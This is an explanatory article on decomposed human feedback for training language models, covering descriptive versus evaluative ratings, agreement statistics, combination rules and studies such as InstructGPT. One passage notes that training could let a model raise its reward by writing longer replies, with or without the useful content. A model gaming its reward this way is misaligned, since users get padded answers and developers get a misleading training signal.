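# Decomposed human feedback: separating descriptive and evaluative ratings for AI training

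## What raters are asked when AI models are trained

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it good at answering questions, because the most likely next sentence on a web page is often not the one a user needs. Developers then train the model further using people's judgments of its outputs, a stage usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In most versions, a rater, usually a paid contractor, sees two or more replies to the same message and says which is better.

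Decomposed feedback asks raters to report what a reply contains separately from how good it is. A stated rule or a fitted model then turns these reports into a verdict. Whether this works is an empirical question.

### From a judgment to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors using a screening test. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The team used those rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model replied to about 31,000 prompts,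 the reward model scored each reply, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This step used no human labels, so the contractors' preferences affected it only through the reward model.

The method worked well enough that other researchers followed it. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

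The step from choices to scores rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

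Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, says a single preference rating combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the rating interface. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used eight points and no tie, which forced raters to favor one reply, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. Developers also collect ratings of single replies, though according to Lambert almost everyone trains on the pairwise choices instead. All of these methods record how good raters think a reply is, but not why. If the longer replies in a dataset also tend to be more accurate, a reward model trained on the choices alone cannot distinguish a preference for length from a preference for accuracy.

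The rater can now be a language model instead of a person. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that 46% of the papers from 2025 used a language model as judge, while 43% used human evaluation. These figures cover how researchers evaluate models, not how companies train them, but the problem of what to ask is the same for human and model judges.

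### Describing a reply and evaluating it

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for back pain. The reply runs to 240 words. It opens with "I'm sorry you're in pain", explains that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist about an alternative. A rater could face any of these items:

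- The reply names the interaction.
- The reply is over 200 words.
- The reply is a good answer.

A *descriptive rating* is a rater's report of whether, or how much, an output has a stated feature, without saying whether that is good. Raters give descriptive ratings when they judge whether a reply "names the interaction" or is "over 200 words". An *evaluative rating* is a rater's judgment of how good or acceptable an output is, or which of two is better. Rating whether a reply "is a good answer" is evaluative, and it is also an *overall rating* because it covers the whole reply. The *combination rule* is the formula, if-then rule or fitted model that turns descriptive ratings into a verdict or a reward. For this user it might be as crude as "fail any reply that does not name the interaction".

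One way to test whether an item is evaluative is to ask whether two raters who see all the same facts about a reply could justifiably answer differently just because they want different things from it. For example, a pharmacist might want two blunt sentences, while a worried patient wants an explanation. If the reply is longer than 200 words, both have to say yes to "over 200 words", but they can disagree on "is a good answer" without either being mistaken, so the second item is evaluative.

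"Names the interaction" counts as descriptive, even though nearly everyone would want a yes here, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If the user had asked for a limerick about warfarin, a paragraph on bleeding risk would be out of place, but a rater should still report that the reply names the interaction.

Other items are vague but still descriptive. For "contains an apology", raters will disagree about "I'm sorry you're in pain", which is sympathy and perhaps not an apology. Their disagreement is about what the word "apology" covers, and a sentence of guidance ("count only apologies for something the chatbot did") would settle most cases. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same point when it distinguishes factual questions (is this feature present?) from normative ones (does this break the rule?). Its factual features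 include whether a dog is large. People can disagree about that while having identical views on whether large dogs belong in apartment buildings.

"Is factually correct" is harder to classify as descriptive or evaluative. It describes whether the reply's statements match the world, so two raters who want opposite things from a reply should give the same answer if they know the same pharmacology. But being correct is good in a way that being long is not, so a rater who answers yes has come close to praising the reply. Applying the item to a whole reply can also involve a judgment about what matters. If every sentence is true but the reply leaves out the bleeding risk, a rater who says it is not factually correct has probably decided that the omission matters. "Contains a statement that contradicts the drug's official label" would leave less room for that judgment.

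"Is helpful" is evaluative because it depends on what the user needed and how much each need counts. A researcher can replace it with something countable, such as whether users who read the reply then avoided ibuprofen. That descriptive measure would probably be useful, but it would be a different item that someone chose to stand in for helpfulness.

### Correctness, goodness and features

Researchers who evaluate text-generating systems have a classification that is similar, but not identical, to the distinction between descriptive and evaluative ratings. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) introduced it in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* because papers were using the same word for different things. For example, three papers from 2020 all reported "fluency", but one didn't really define it, one used it to mean grammatical and well-formed, and one used it to mean grammatical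 and logical.

The classification became a question on a standard form for reporting experiments, which Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, published with these three definitions:

- **Correctness.** It is possible to state, for all outputs in general, the conditions under which an output is as correct as it can be. A text with no grammatical errors has reached the top for grammaticality.
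- **Goodness.** There is no general way to say when an output is as good as it can be, only which of two is better. A text free of disfluencies might still be more fluent.
- **Feature.** More of the property is better in some settings and worse in others. Specificity is an example.

The current version of the scheme is a taxonomy of 111 criteria, presented in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025). Most of the items above fit into it.

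| Item | Class | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 words | Feature (Output Length) | Descriptive |
| Contains an apology | Feature | Descriptive |
| Names the interaction | Feature; correctness where the task demands it | Descriptive |
| Is factually correct | Correctness (Factual Truth) | Descriptive, with a built-in good end |
| Is helpful | Goodness (Usefulness) | Evaluative |
| Is a good answer | None of the three | Evaluative, overall |

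Feature items ask for description, and goodness items ask for evaluation. Correctness items involve both. A rater who counts spelling errors is describing the text, but someone first had to decide what counts as an error, and that decision is evaluative. Yang and colleagues added a separate "Overall Quality" category for overall ratings when they sorted thousands of criteria into the taxonomy.

The two schemes diverge because the taxonomy sorts criteria by what would make one system better than another, while descriptive ratings leave that judgment to the combination rule. Every definition in the taxonomy begins "A better system", even the one for length, where the purpose determines whether longer or shorter is better. A criterion's class can also change with the setting. Belz, Mille and Howcroft note that less fluency might be preferable in expressionist poetry, which would make fluency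 a feature.

When a criterion's name does not match the question put to raters, the 2025 taxonomy classifies the criterion by the question. One study measured what it called "naturalness" by asking whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so the taxonomy lists it under native-speaker likeness. In AI training, by the same reasoning, an item headed "Safety information" is descriptive if raters must say whether the reply mentions bleeding and evaluative if they must say how well the reply handles safety.

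### Two easy confusions

Many rating schemes ask for separate scores from 1 to 5 on aspects such as helpfulness, safety and clarity. People sometimes call this decomposed feedback, but each score is still an evaluation. A rater who gives the warfarin reply a 4 for safety has weighed the warning, its wording and its position in the text by their own standard, and the score records none of those judgments. Splitting feedback by aspect is independent of asking for descriptions, so a scheme can do either or both. It does both if, for example, it covers safety by asking whether the reply names the interaction and whether it tells the user to consult a pharmacist.

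Splitting ratings by aspect may also yield less separate information than the number of scores suggests. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite evaluations in which seemingly very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, in some cases even though the experimenters had collected the scores separately to keep the criteria distinct. The better systems may really have been better at everything, or the raters' general impression of a text may have influenced each score, which psychologists call the halo effect. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

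The word "descriptive" can also cause confusion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) use it for annotation that invites raters to apply their own beliefs, so the dataset becomes a kind of survey. They use "prescriptive" for annotation in which raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. Their descriptive question was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The answer describes the rater, and in the terms used here it is an evaluative rating, or something very close to one.

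Balagopalan and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They count both of these paradigms as descriptive because both collect assessments of (subjective) facts and neither asks directly whether a post violates a policy. A dataset labelled "descriptive" may therefore contain personal opinions, applications of a detailed guideline or reports of single features, and readers can tell which only from the wording of the question raters were asked.

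### Agreement, chance and validity

The most common argument for descriptive items is that raters agree on them more. Raw agreement can be misleading evidence for this, because it is high for any item that nearly always gets the same answer.

Take two raters who check 100 replies for "names the interaction". Each says yes 90 times, and they give the same answer on 90 of the replies. That sounds excellent. But suppose each had answered at random while keeping the habit of saying yes nine times in ten. They would both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually used:

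κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is middling. Both raters said yes on 85 replies, both said no on 5, and they split on the other 10. These counts are more worrying than the 90% agreement, because replies that lack the warning could hurt someone, and of the ten that one rater marked as missing it, the other marked only five.

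If each rater had said yes half the time, expected agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common the feature is as well as on how carefully people read. Comparing kappas between a rare feature and an evenly split verdict can mislead in either direction, so the comparison should include the raw agreement figures and base rates.

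Röttger and colleagues report both raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that gave its personal view agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first group and 71% in the second, so chance could account for most of the first group's agreement. The third group, a control, was asked the impersonal question of whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition and no further guidelines. It agreed no more than the personal-view group did (72.5%, kappa 0.15), so the higher agreement seems to have come from the detailed guidelines rather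 than the impersonal question. High agreement on an item meant to be descriptive may therefore reflect how well the item was specified rather than whether it was descriptive.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items being rated. If differences between replies account for a variance of 3, and differences between raters plus random error account for 1, the intraclass correlation is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Some versions ignore steady differences in harshness, so a rater who is always one point stricter doesn't lower the correlation, while others count those differences as disagreement. The correlation is higher for the average of several raters' scores than for a single rater's scores. It drops when the replies are much alike, for a similar reason that kappa drops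 when nearly every answer is yes.

None of these numbers measures *validity*, which is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Two raters who both believe that ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin will agree that a dangerous reply "is factually correct". With decomposed feedback, raters may report a feature wrongly, or the rule that combines their ratings may turn accurate reports into a wrong overall score. For example, a rule that used word counts to score medical safety would be nearly worthless, even though word counts measure length almost perfectly.

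Low agreement between raters, such as a kappa of 0.20, is a fault in some projects but not in others. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a survey invites personal views, agreement can at best show how subjective the task is. When guidelines are supposed to determine the answer, disagreement means that somebody misapplied them or that they were inadequate.

### Why anyone would separate them

The case for collecting descriptive ratings separately rests on several hypotheses, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that people with different values can still agree on what a reply contains. For this to matter much, raters would have to agree more on descriptive items than on evaluative items specified just as carefully, and their descriptions would also have to be accurate.

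A choice between two replies doesn't record the rater's reason, so a reward model may learn to favour length or a confident tone along with substance. If raters separately report a reply's length and whether it includes a warning, a developer can reward the warning and give length no weight. This should show up in the trained model's behaviour, provided that the listed features cover what matters. If the list omits something important, training won't reward the model for supplying it.

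The rating method also affects who decides how to weigh brevity against thoroughness. Contractors who give overall ratings each decide this privately, and their decisions go into the reward. A combination rule sets the weights in one place, where others can read them, dispute them and change them without paying for new reports. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point in favour of explicit guidelines, which people can review and challenge. Balagopalan and colleagues describe the legal version, in which a sound decision cites the facts that the rule depends on, for instance that a post dehumanised a religious group and that the platform's code forbids this. They also acknowledge that a "just the facts" approach would tempt anyone worried about racial or gender bias in human verdicts.

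They think normative judgment "is a holistic process that cannot be neatly decomposed" into finding facts and applying a rule, and that systems built on that decomposition may offer a false promise of objectivity. This claim is also testable. If it is right, the verdicts a rule computes from people's reports will differ systematically from the verdicts the same kind of people give when asked directly, and someone will have to decide which the model should learn. Some items may not allow the separation at all, because a word in the question, such as "condescending", both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such words thick terms.

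## Combining descriptive reports into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number, or at least a verdict, for each reply, so a developer who collects descriptive reports still has to choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines how much harm a wrong report does. It also contains the value judgments that raters no longer make, such as how much a warning matters compared with brevity.

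### Three rules for the warfarin question

The user on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen could get any of three replies. Reply A is the 240-word answer that explains the bleeding risk and sends the user to a pharmacist. Reply B is one line: "Don't take ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding." Reply C is also short, but it is dangerous: "Ibuprofen adds to warfarin's bleeding risk, but 400 mg for a day or two is safe."

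The simplest way to combine the reports is an if-then rule under which a reply is a violation if it has any feature the developer forbids. Suppose the forbidden features are calling the drug combination safe, giving a dose of ibuprofen and telling the user to stop taking warfarin. C has two of these and fails, while A and B pass. People can easily read this rule and argue about it, but it can't rank A against B, so training on it would push the model away from C without favouring A or B.

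A weighted sum can rank them. The developer gives each feature some points and adds up the points for the features that a reply has:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and w is the number of points. With 3 points for naming the interaction, 2 for sending the user to a pharmacist and −1 for running over 200 words, A scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and B scores 3. If the developer disliked length more and set the length penalty at −3, A would drop to 2 and B would score higher.

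Instead of choosing the points, a developer can infer them from people's choices. Raters report the features and also say which of two replies they prefer. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make those choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, with the weighted sum in place of the reward model's score. The arithmetic is easiest for pairs of replies that differ in a single feature. If raters pick the reply with the feature 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the weight is the natural logarithm of 9. Suppose the raters' choices came out like this:

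| Feature | Developer's points | Raters choose the reply that has it | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction | 3 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Sends the user to a pharmacist | 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Over 200 words | −1 | 60% | 0.41 |

A and B both name the interaction, so A's score is higher by the sum of the other two weights, about 1.25 points, and the model predicts that 78% of raters will prefer A. In real data many features vary at once, so the regression finds the weights that best fit all the choices together. Rule-based rewards and compositional preference models both use a language model to answer the items and fit their weights to comparisons between replies.

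The developer wanted to penalise length, but the regression rewards it because these raters slightly prefer long replies. With a weighted sum, the developer can at least see this and overwrite the weight of 0.41.

### How reporting errors travel

Raters will report some features wrongly. Assume that they do so 5% of the time and that mistakes on different features are unrelated. Under the if-then rule, a clean reply passes only if all three reports are correct, so the chance of wrongly flagging it is

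1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

or about 14%. With ten forbidden features it would be 40%. The rule errs less often in the other direction. A reply with one forbidden feature escapes only if the rater misses that feature and makes no false report about the other two, which happens 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5% of the time.

False flags do the most damage when violations are rare. If 50 replies in 1,000 have one forbidden feature each, the rule flags about 48 of them and 135 of the 950 clean ones, so about three-quarters of the penalties would go to acceptable replies.

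One remedy is to ask three raters about each feature and take the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least two raters are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of wrongly flagging a clean reply falls to 1 − 0.99275³, or about 2%, and the share of correct flags in the example with 1,000 replies rises to about 71%.

Voting on each feature prevents more errors than voting on the final verdict. If each of the three raters applied the whole rule and the developer took the majority verdict, 5.5% of clean replies would be wrongly flagged, for the same amount of work. Two raters who make mistakes on different features would both reach the wrong verdict and outvote the third, whereas a vote on each feature corrects both mistakes. Neither kind of vote helps if the raters share a misunderstanding, for instance about whether "the usual amount"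 counts as giving a dose.

Pathology offers a real example of descriptive reports limiting the verdicts based on them. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) measured how far nine pathologists agreed on the type of a patient's Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and on the features that define each type. The pathologists agreed comparatively easily on whether nodules and lacunar cells were present, and they agreed best on the type that depends on those features.

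In a weighted sum, errors can partly cancel. Suppose the report on item k is off by an error with standard deviation σₖ, and the errors on items j and k have a correlation of ρⱼₖ. The score is then off by the weighted sum of the errors, which has a variance of

Σ wₖ²σₖ² + 2 Σ wⱼwₖρⱼₖσⱼσₖ

where the second sum runs over every pair of different items. It is zero if the errors are independent and grows as they tend to go in the same direction. For n items with weights of 1/n, errors of one unit and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the expression simplifies to

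1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n

With five items and independent errors, the variance is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.45, less than half that of a single item. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.77. At that correlation, the standard deviation stays above √0.5, or 0.71, however many items are added.

Training depends on which of two replies scores higher, so these figures are more useful when converted into ranking error rates. Suppose one reply is better by half a unit, and the errors are normally distributed and unrelated between the two replies. A single rating with an error of one unit would put the replies in the wrong order 36% of the time. The five-item score would do so 21% of the time if errors were independent across items, but 32% of the time if they were correlated, which removes most of the benefit of using five items. The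 halo effect would produce this kind of correlation, since a rater who likes a reply overall may round every answer up. A developer could reduce the correlation by giving different items to different raters.

*Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) derives the conditions under which adding up separate judgments is more consistent than judging the whole. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) tested this by having people evaluate the same options twice. The summed judgments had significantly less random error than the overall ones, but five attributes did no better than three. One possible reason is that the errors were correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, averaging five equally noisy items instead of three would lower the error's standard deviation only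 from 0.82 to 0.77 times that of a single item.

In *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), a Virginia Tech thesis, participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs in two sessions two weeks apart, using anything from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve attributes. The more attributes they rated, the less their scores changed between sessions, though the gains diminished. But the correlation between the two sessions did not change significantly. An average of twelve ratings tends to be near the middle of the scale, so the scores may have changed less partly because they were less spread out. A steadier score is of little use for training unless it also ranks replies more consistently.

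### Experts who code and formulas that combine

Psychologists argued for this division of labour decades before anyone trained a chatbot. Robyn Dawes made the best-known case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

The clearest example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had survived. The correlations were virtually zero, and some went in the wrong direction. Yet the coded features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression. The doctors had evidently seen relevant features in the biopsies, but their overall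 ratings didn't reflect them.

Dawes also compared several ways of setting the weights. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome. "Model of the judge" means a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own predictions. The random weights had the right sign but a random size.

| Outcome predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
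|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The model of the judge did better than the judge every time. Dawes first explained this by saying that the model keeps the judge's policy and drops the inconsistency, but that explanation looks weaker because random weights do about as well. The weights hardly seem to matter as long as the features are well chosen and each weight has the right sign. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan concluded that the skill is in choosing the right variables, and that simply adding them is then enough. The variables must also be on a common scale. If a developer entered A's word count, 240, beside items worth 0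 or 1, the score would depend almost entirely on length.

One limit on applying this to AI training is that these studies had an outcome to predict, such as survival or grades. Most chatbot replies have no such outcome, only people's opinions of the reply. If overall ratings define accuracy, a formula can't be more accurate than those ratings. At most it can remove some of the noise in them.

The other is that the formulas were ranking a fixed set of students or patients, whereas a language model changes in response to the score. If two features are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, which is why the exact weights matter so little. Dawes notes that this holds only as long as the features aren't negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the two sums correlate at only 0.50, so the weights matter a good deal. Training could easily produce negative correlations, because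 once the model has made all the improvements that don't make another feature worse, the remaining ones involve trade-offs, such as thoroughness against brevity.

Direct comparisons of separate and overall ratings have had more mixed results. The US National Institutes of Health declined to score grant proposals by separate criteria, on the grounds that nobody had tested the method on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) tested it at scientific conventions, where some people gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of six sessions, significantly in three, and the difference across all the sessions was significant. The difference for posters was in the same direction but was not significant.

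*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compared overall ratings with separate ratings in evaluations of colleges and job applicants. Summed ratings followed the colleges' features more closely than overall ratings did, but a sum of ratings of four features is almost bound to do so. The summed ratings also matched people's choices between pairs of colleges better when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants preferred giving overall ratings in all three experiments. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier to take irrelevant information into account. The experiment with job applicants gave this some support, since separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between relevant and irrelevant information.

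In a 1980 study by Cornelius and Lyness, whose abstract appears in Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013), 115 workers described their own jobs on 13 scales. Combining separate judgments with a formula improved agreement, but simple overall judgments were just as effective. The workers knew their own jobs well, which may be why they had no trouble putting the information together.

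Most of this evidence concerns splitting a judgment into parts, and the parts were often evaluations themselves. In the 2010 experiments, for example, people evaluated each feature of a college. The doctors in Einhorn's study came closer to giving descriptive ratings. That study has the most striking result, but it is a single study of one disease.

### Missing features and features that interact

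The weighted sum for the warfarin question has a serious flaw because the list has no item for calling the combination safe. Reply C calls it safe but still scores 3, the same as B, because it names the interaction, doesn't mention a pharmacist and is short. Perfectly accurate reports or more raters wouldn't fix this.

If the developer chose the weights, a feature missing from the list adds nothing to the reward, and training may even remove it from the model's responses. For example, if nobody listed "explains which signs of bleeding need urgent care", the model would get a higher reward by leaving that explanation out, because the rule penalizes each added word.

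When a regression sets the weights, the missing feature distorts the others. In a linear regression with one listed feature and one missing one,

fitted weight = true weight of the listed feature + d × true weight of the missing feature

where d is how much more common the missing feature is in replies that have the listed one. Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way. Suppose raters care about the urgent-care advice (weight 2) and not at all about length (weight 0), but 70% of long replies contain the advice and only 20% of short ones do. Then d is 0.5, and length gets a weight of about 1. That weight predicts the raters' choices reasonably well. In training, however, the model can collect the point by writing more, with or without the advice.

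Matching people's choices is therefore weak evidence of having found their reasons. Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written by such judges with human critiques of the same pairs of replies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the reply that people preferred, its critique failed to match the human reasons 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. Some of those critiques may have given other good reasons, but a judge choosing between two replies can often be right by luck.

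A weighted sum also assumes that each feature is worth the same whatever else is true. Giving a dose of ibuprofen is useful to a healthy person with back pain and dangerous to this user, and a single weight can't be both positive and negative. The developer could add an exception ("if the user takes warfarin, giving a dose is a violation"), write separate items for each prompt or add a term for each pair of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, so adding the pairs would give the regression 55 weights to fit instead of 10. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations each before they predict new cases better than equal weights, which would mean roughly 800 to 1,100 comparisons instead of 150 to 200. The true requirement is probably higher, because a choice between two replies contains less information than a numerical outcome.

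Interactions that never reverse a feature's direction are much less of a problem. In a 1961 experiment that Dawes describes, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was ij + jk + ik, which consists entirely of interactions. A plain sum of the three dimensions still correlated at 0.97 with the true value. People's estimates correlated at 0.84, even though the participants had received feedback after every trial.

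Features can also overlap. "Names the interaction" and "mentions bleeding" nearly always occur together in replies to this user, so a developer who gives points for both rewards the same warning twice. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compared two versions of a system that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. One wrongly assumed that observations were independent of each other once the disease was known, while the other modelled the dependencies between them. It found that the better diagnoses outweighed the extra cost of building the more complex version, and that the system was at least as accurate as the expert whose knowledge it used. So exceptions and dependencies can be worth modelling, at least where a mistake is serious and an expert can specify them.

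People may also make unwritten exceptions to a rule, so applying the rule to accurate reports can produce verdicts they would reject. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this possibility with dress codes and rules about pets.

### Who sets the weights

Somebody has to decide that a warning is worth 3 points and brevity 1. The candidates are the developer, a regression on raters' preferences and the public, and they need different things from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the possibilities by what raters are there to do:

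- Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's views to cases that the developer has no time to judge. The developer can overrule them whenever they get those views wrong.
- Under *evidence*, raters help establish something independent of the developer, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive.
- Under *authority*, raters decide because they represent the people affected. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

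Each role calls for different raters and a different check on their work. A developer who wants evidence about medication doses should choose people who know about medication, and can reasonably treat disagreement as a sign of error. A developer who wants authority needs a random, representative sample and can't discard people for disagreeing, because the sample is meant to represent that disagreement too. Coyne therefore recommends collecting ratings of each quality separately, using the raters and checks that suit it.

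Descriptive ratings fit the evidence role well, because whether a reply names the interaction doesn't depend on anyone's standing. The weights are harder, because reasonable people can keep disagreeing about how much length a warning justifies. Coyne thinks that either extension or authority can be appropriate where no independent standard settles a question. Coyne leans towards extension for style, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, and favours authority for politically controversial matters. Coyne admits that splitting feedback doesn't settle how to weigh one quality against another, but points out that any single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it.

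A developer that fits the weights by regression still chooses them indirectly when it selects the raters. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when it selected InstructGPT's contractors, so weights fitted to those contractors' preferences would largely be the researchers' own. Coyne warns that a company that presents such ratings as the public's decision, or as independent expertise, could appear to hand off responsibility that it still has.

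In the 1970s the city of Denver tried separating the description from the weights. Its police wanted hollow-point bullets, civil liberties and minority groups objected, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. As Dawes recounts, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker without causing serious injury or endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three dimensions but didn't recommend one. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the dimensions equally and found a bullet that the city council accepted. It stopped attackers better than the existing bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so any positive weights would have favoured it over the old one. AI developers can't count on finding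 an option that is better on every dimension when people disagree about whether a reply should be thorough or short.

The public can set the weights only if people can state them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether they can, using the public dataset PRISM. In late 2023, PRISM's 1,396 participants said how important seven qualities of AI replies were to them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers computed twelve features from the text of 29,347 answers. Seven of these features approximated the qualities in the survey. For example, the number of cautionary phrases was used as a measure of safety.

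On average, stated priorities did not work as weights. People who cared more about a quality, such as safety, generally did not give more credit for its stand-in, such as cautionary phrases. A one-step increase in a quality's relative importance to a person changed the weight on its stand-in by 0.09 rating points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Length had the largest weight, although the survey hadn't mentioned it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points.

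The stand-ins were crude, though. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of how factual, safe or helpful each model was, stated priorities did correlate with ratings, with an average effect of 0.85 points. People's priorities seem to be real, but they concern evaluative qualities that people perceive in a reply. A combination rule needs weights on descriptive features, and a survey about "safety" doesn't provide them. The large weight on length should also be treated with caution. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative, and length may have been a proxy for content that none of the twelve features captured, as it was for the urgent-care advice.

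Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for more detail gave length more weight. A developer who wants the public to set the weights would probably learn more by asking people whether a reply about a drug interaction should run past 200 words than by asking how much they value conciseness.

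Giving each user separate weights is less promising, at least with little data. Participants differed in how much they rewarded length, but they had a median of six conversations each, so Chen and colleagues could hardly estimate any one person's weights. A pooled model ranked pairs of unseen answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while improving the pooled model raised it by 1.11.

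## Training with human flags, rule judgments, error marks and attribute scores

The arithmetic of combination rules doesn't show whether separate reports produce better-trained models. Since 2022, several teams have collected such reports from people on a large scale, though not all of them used the reports in the reward.

### The flags on InstructGPT's form

Ouyang and colleagues collected more feedback from OpenAI's contractors than InstructGPT's training method needed. The contractors gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes/no questions about it. After rating every output for a prompt, usually between four and nine, they ranked the outputs.

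Several of the yes/no flags are descriptive. Contractors reported whether an output contained sexual or violent content, expressed an opinion, expressed a moral judgment, or made up information that wasn't in the text it was supposed to use. The flag "inappropriate for customer assistant" is evaluative, while "gives harmful advice" and "denigrates a protected class" combine description and evaluation.

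The OpenAI team first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. The team replaced it with the narrower flags, such as whether a story contains violence, which a contractor can judge without knowing whether the customer is a novelist.

The reward depended only on the rankings, not on the flags or the 1 to 7 score. The team used the flags to compare finished models. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and it followed explicit constraints more often. Most of the other flags were too rare to show a significant difference between models, so they would also have given a reward model few examples to learn from.

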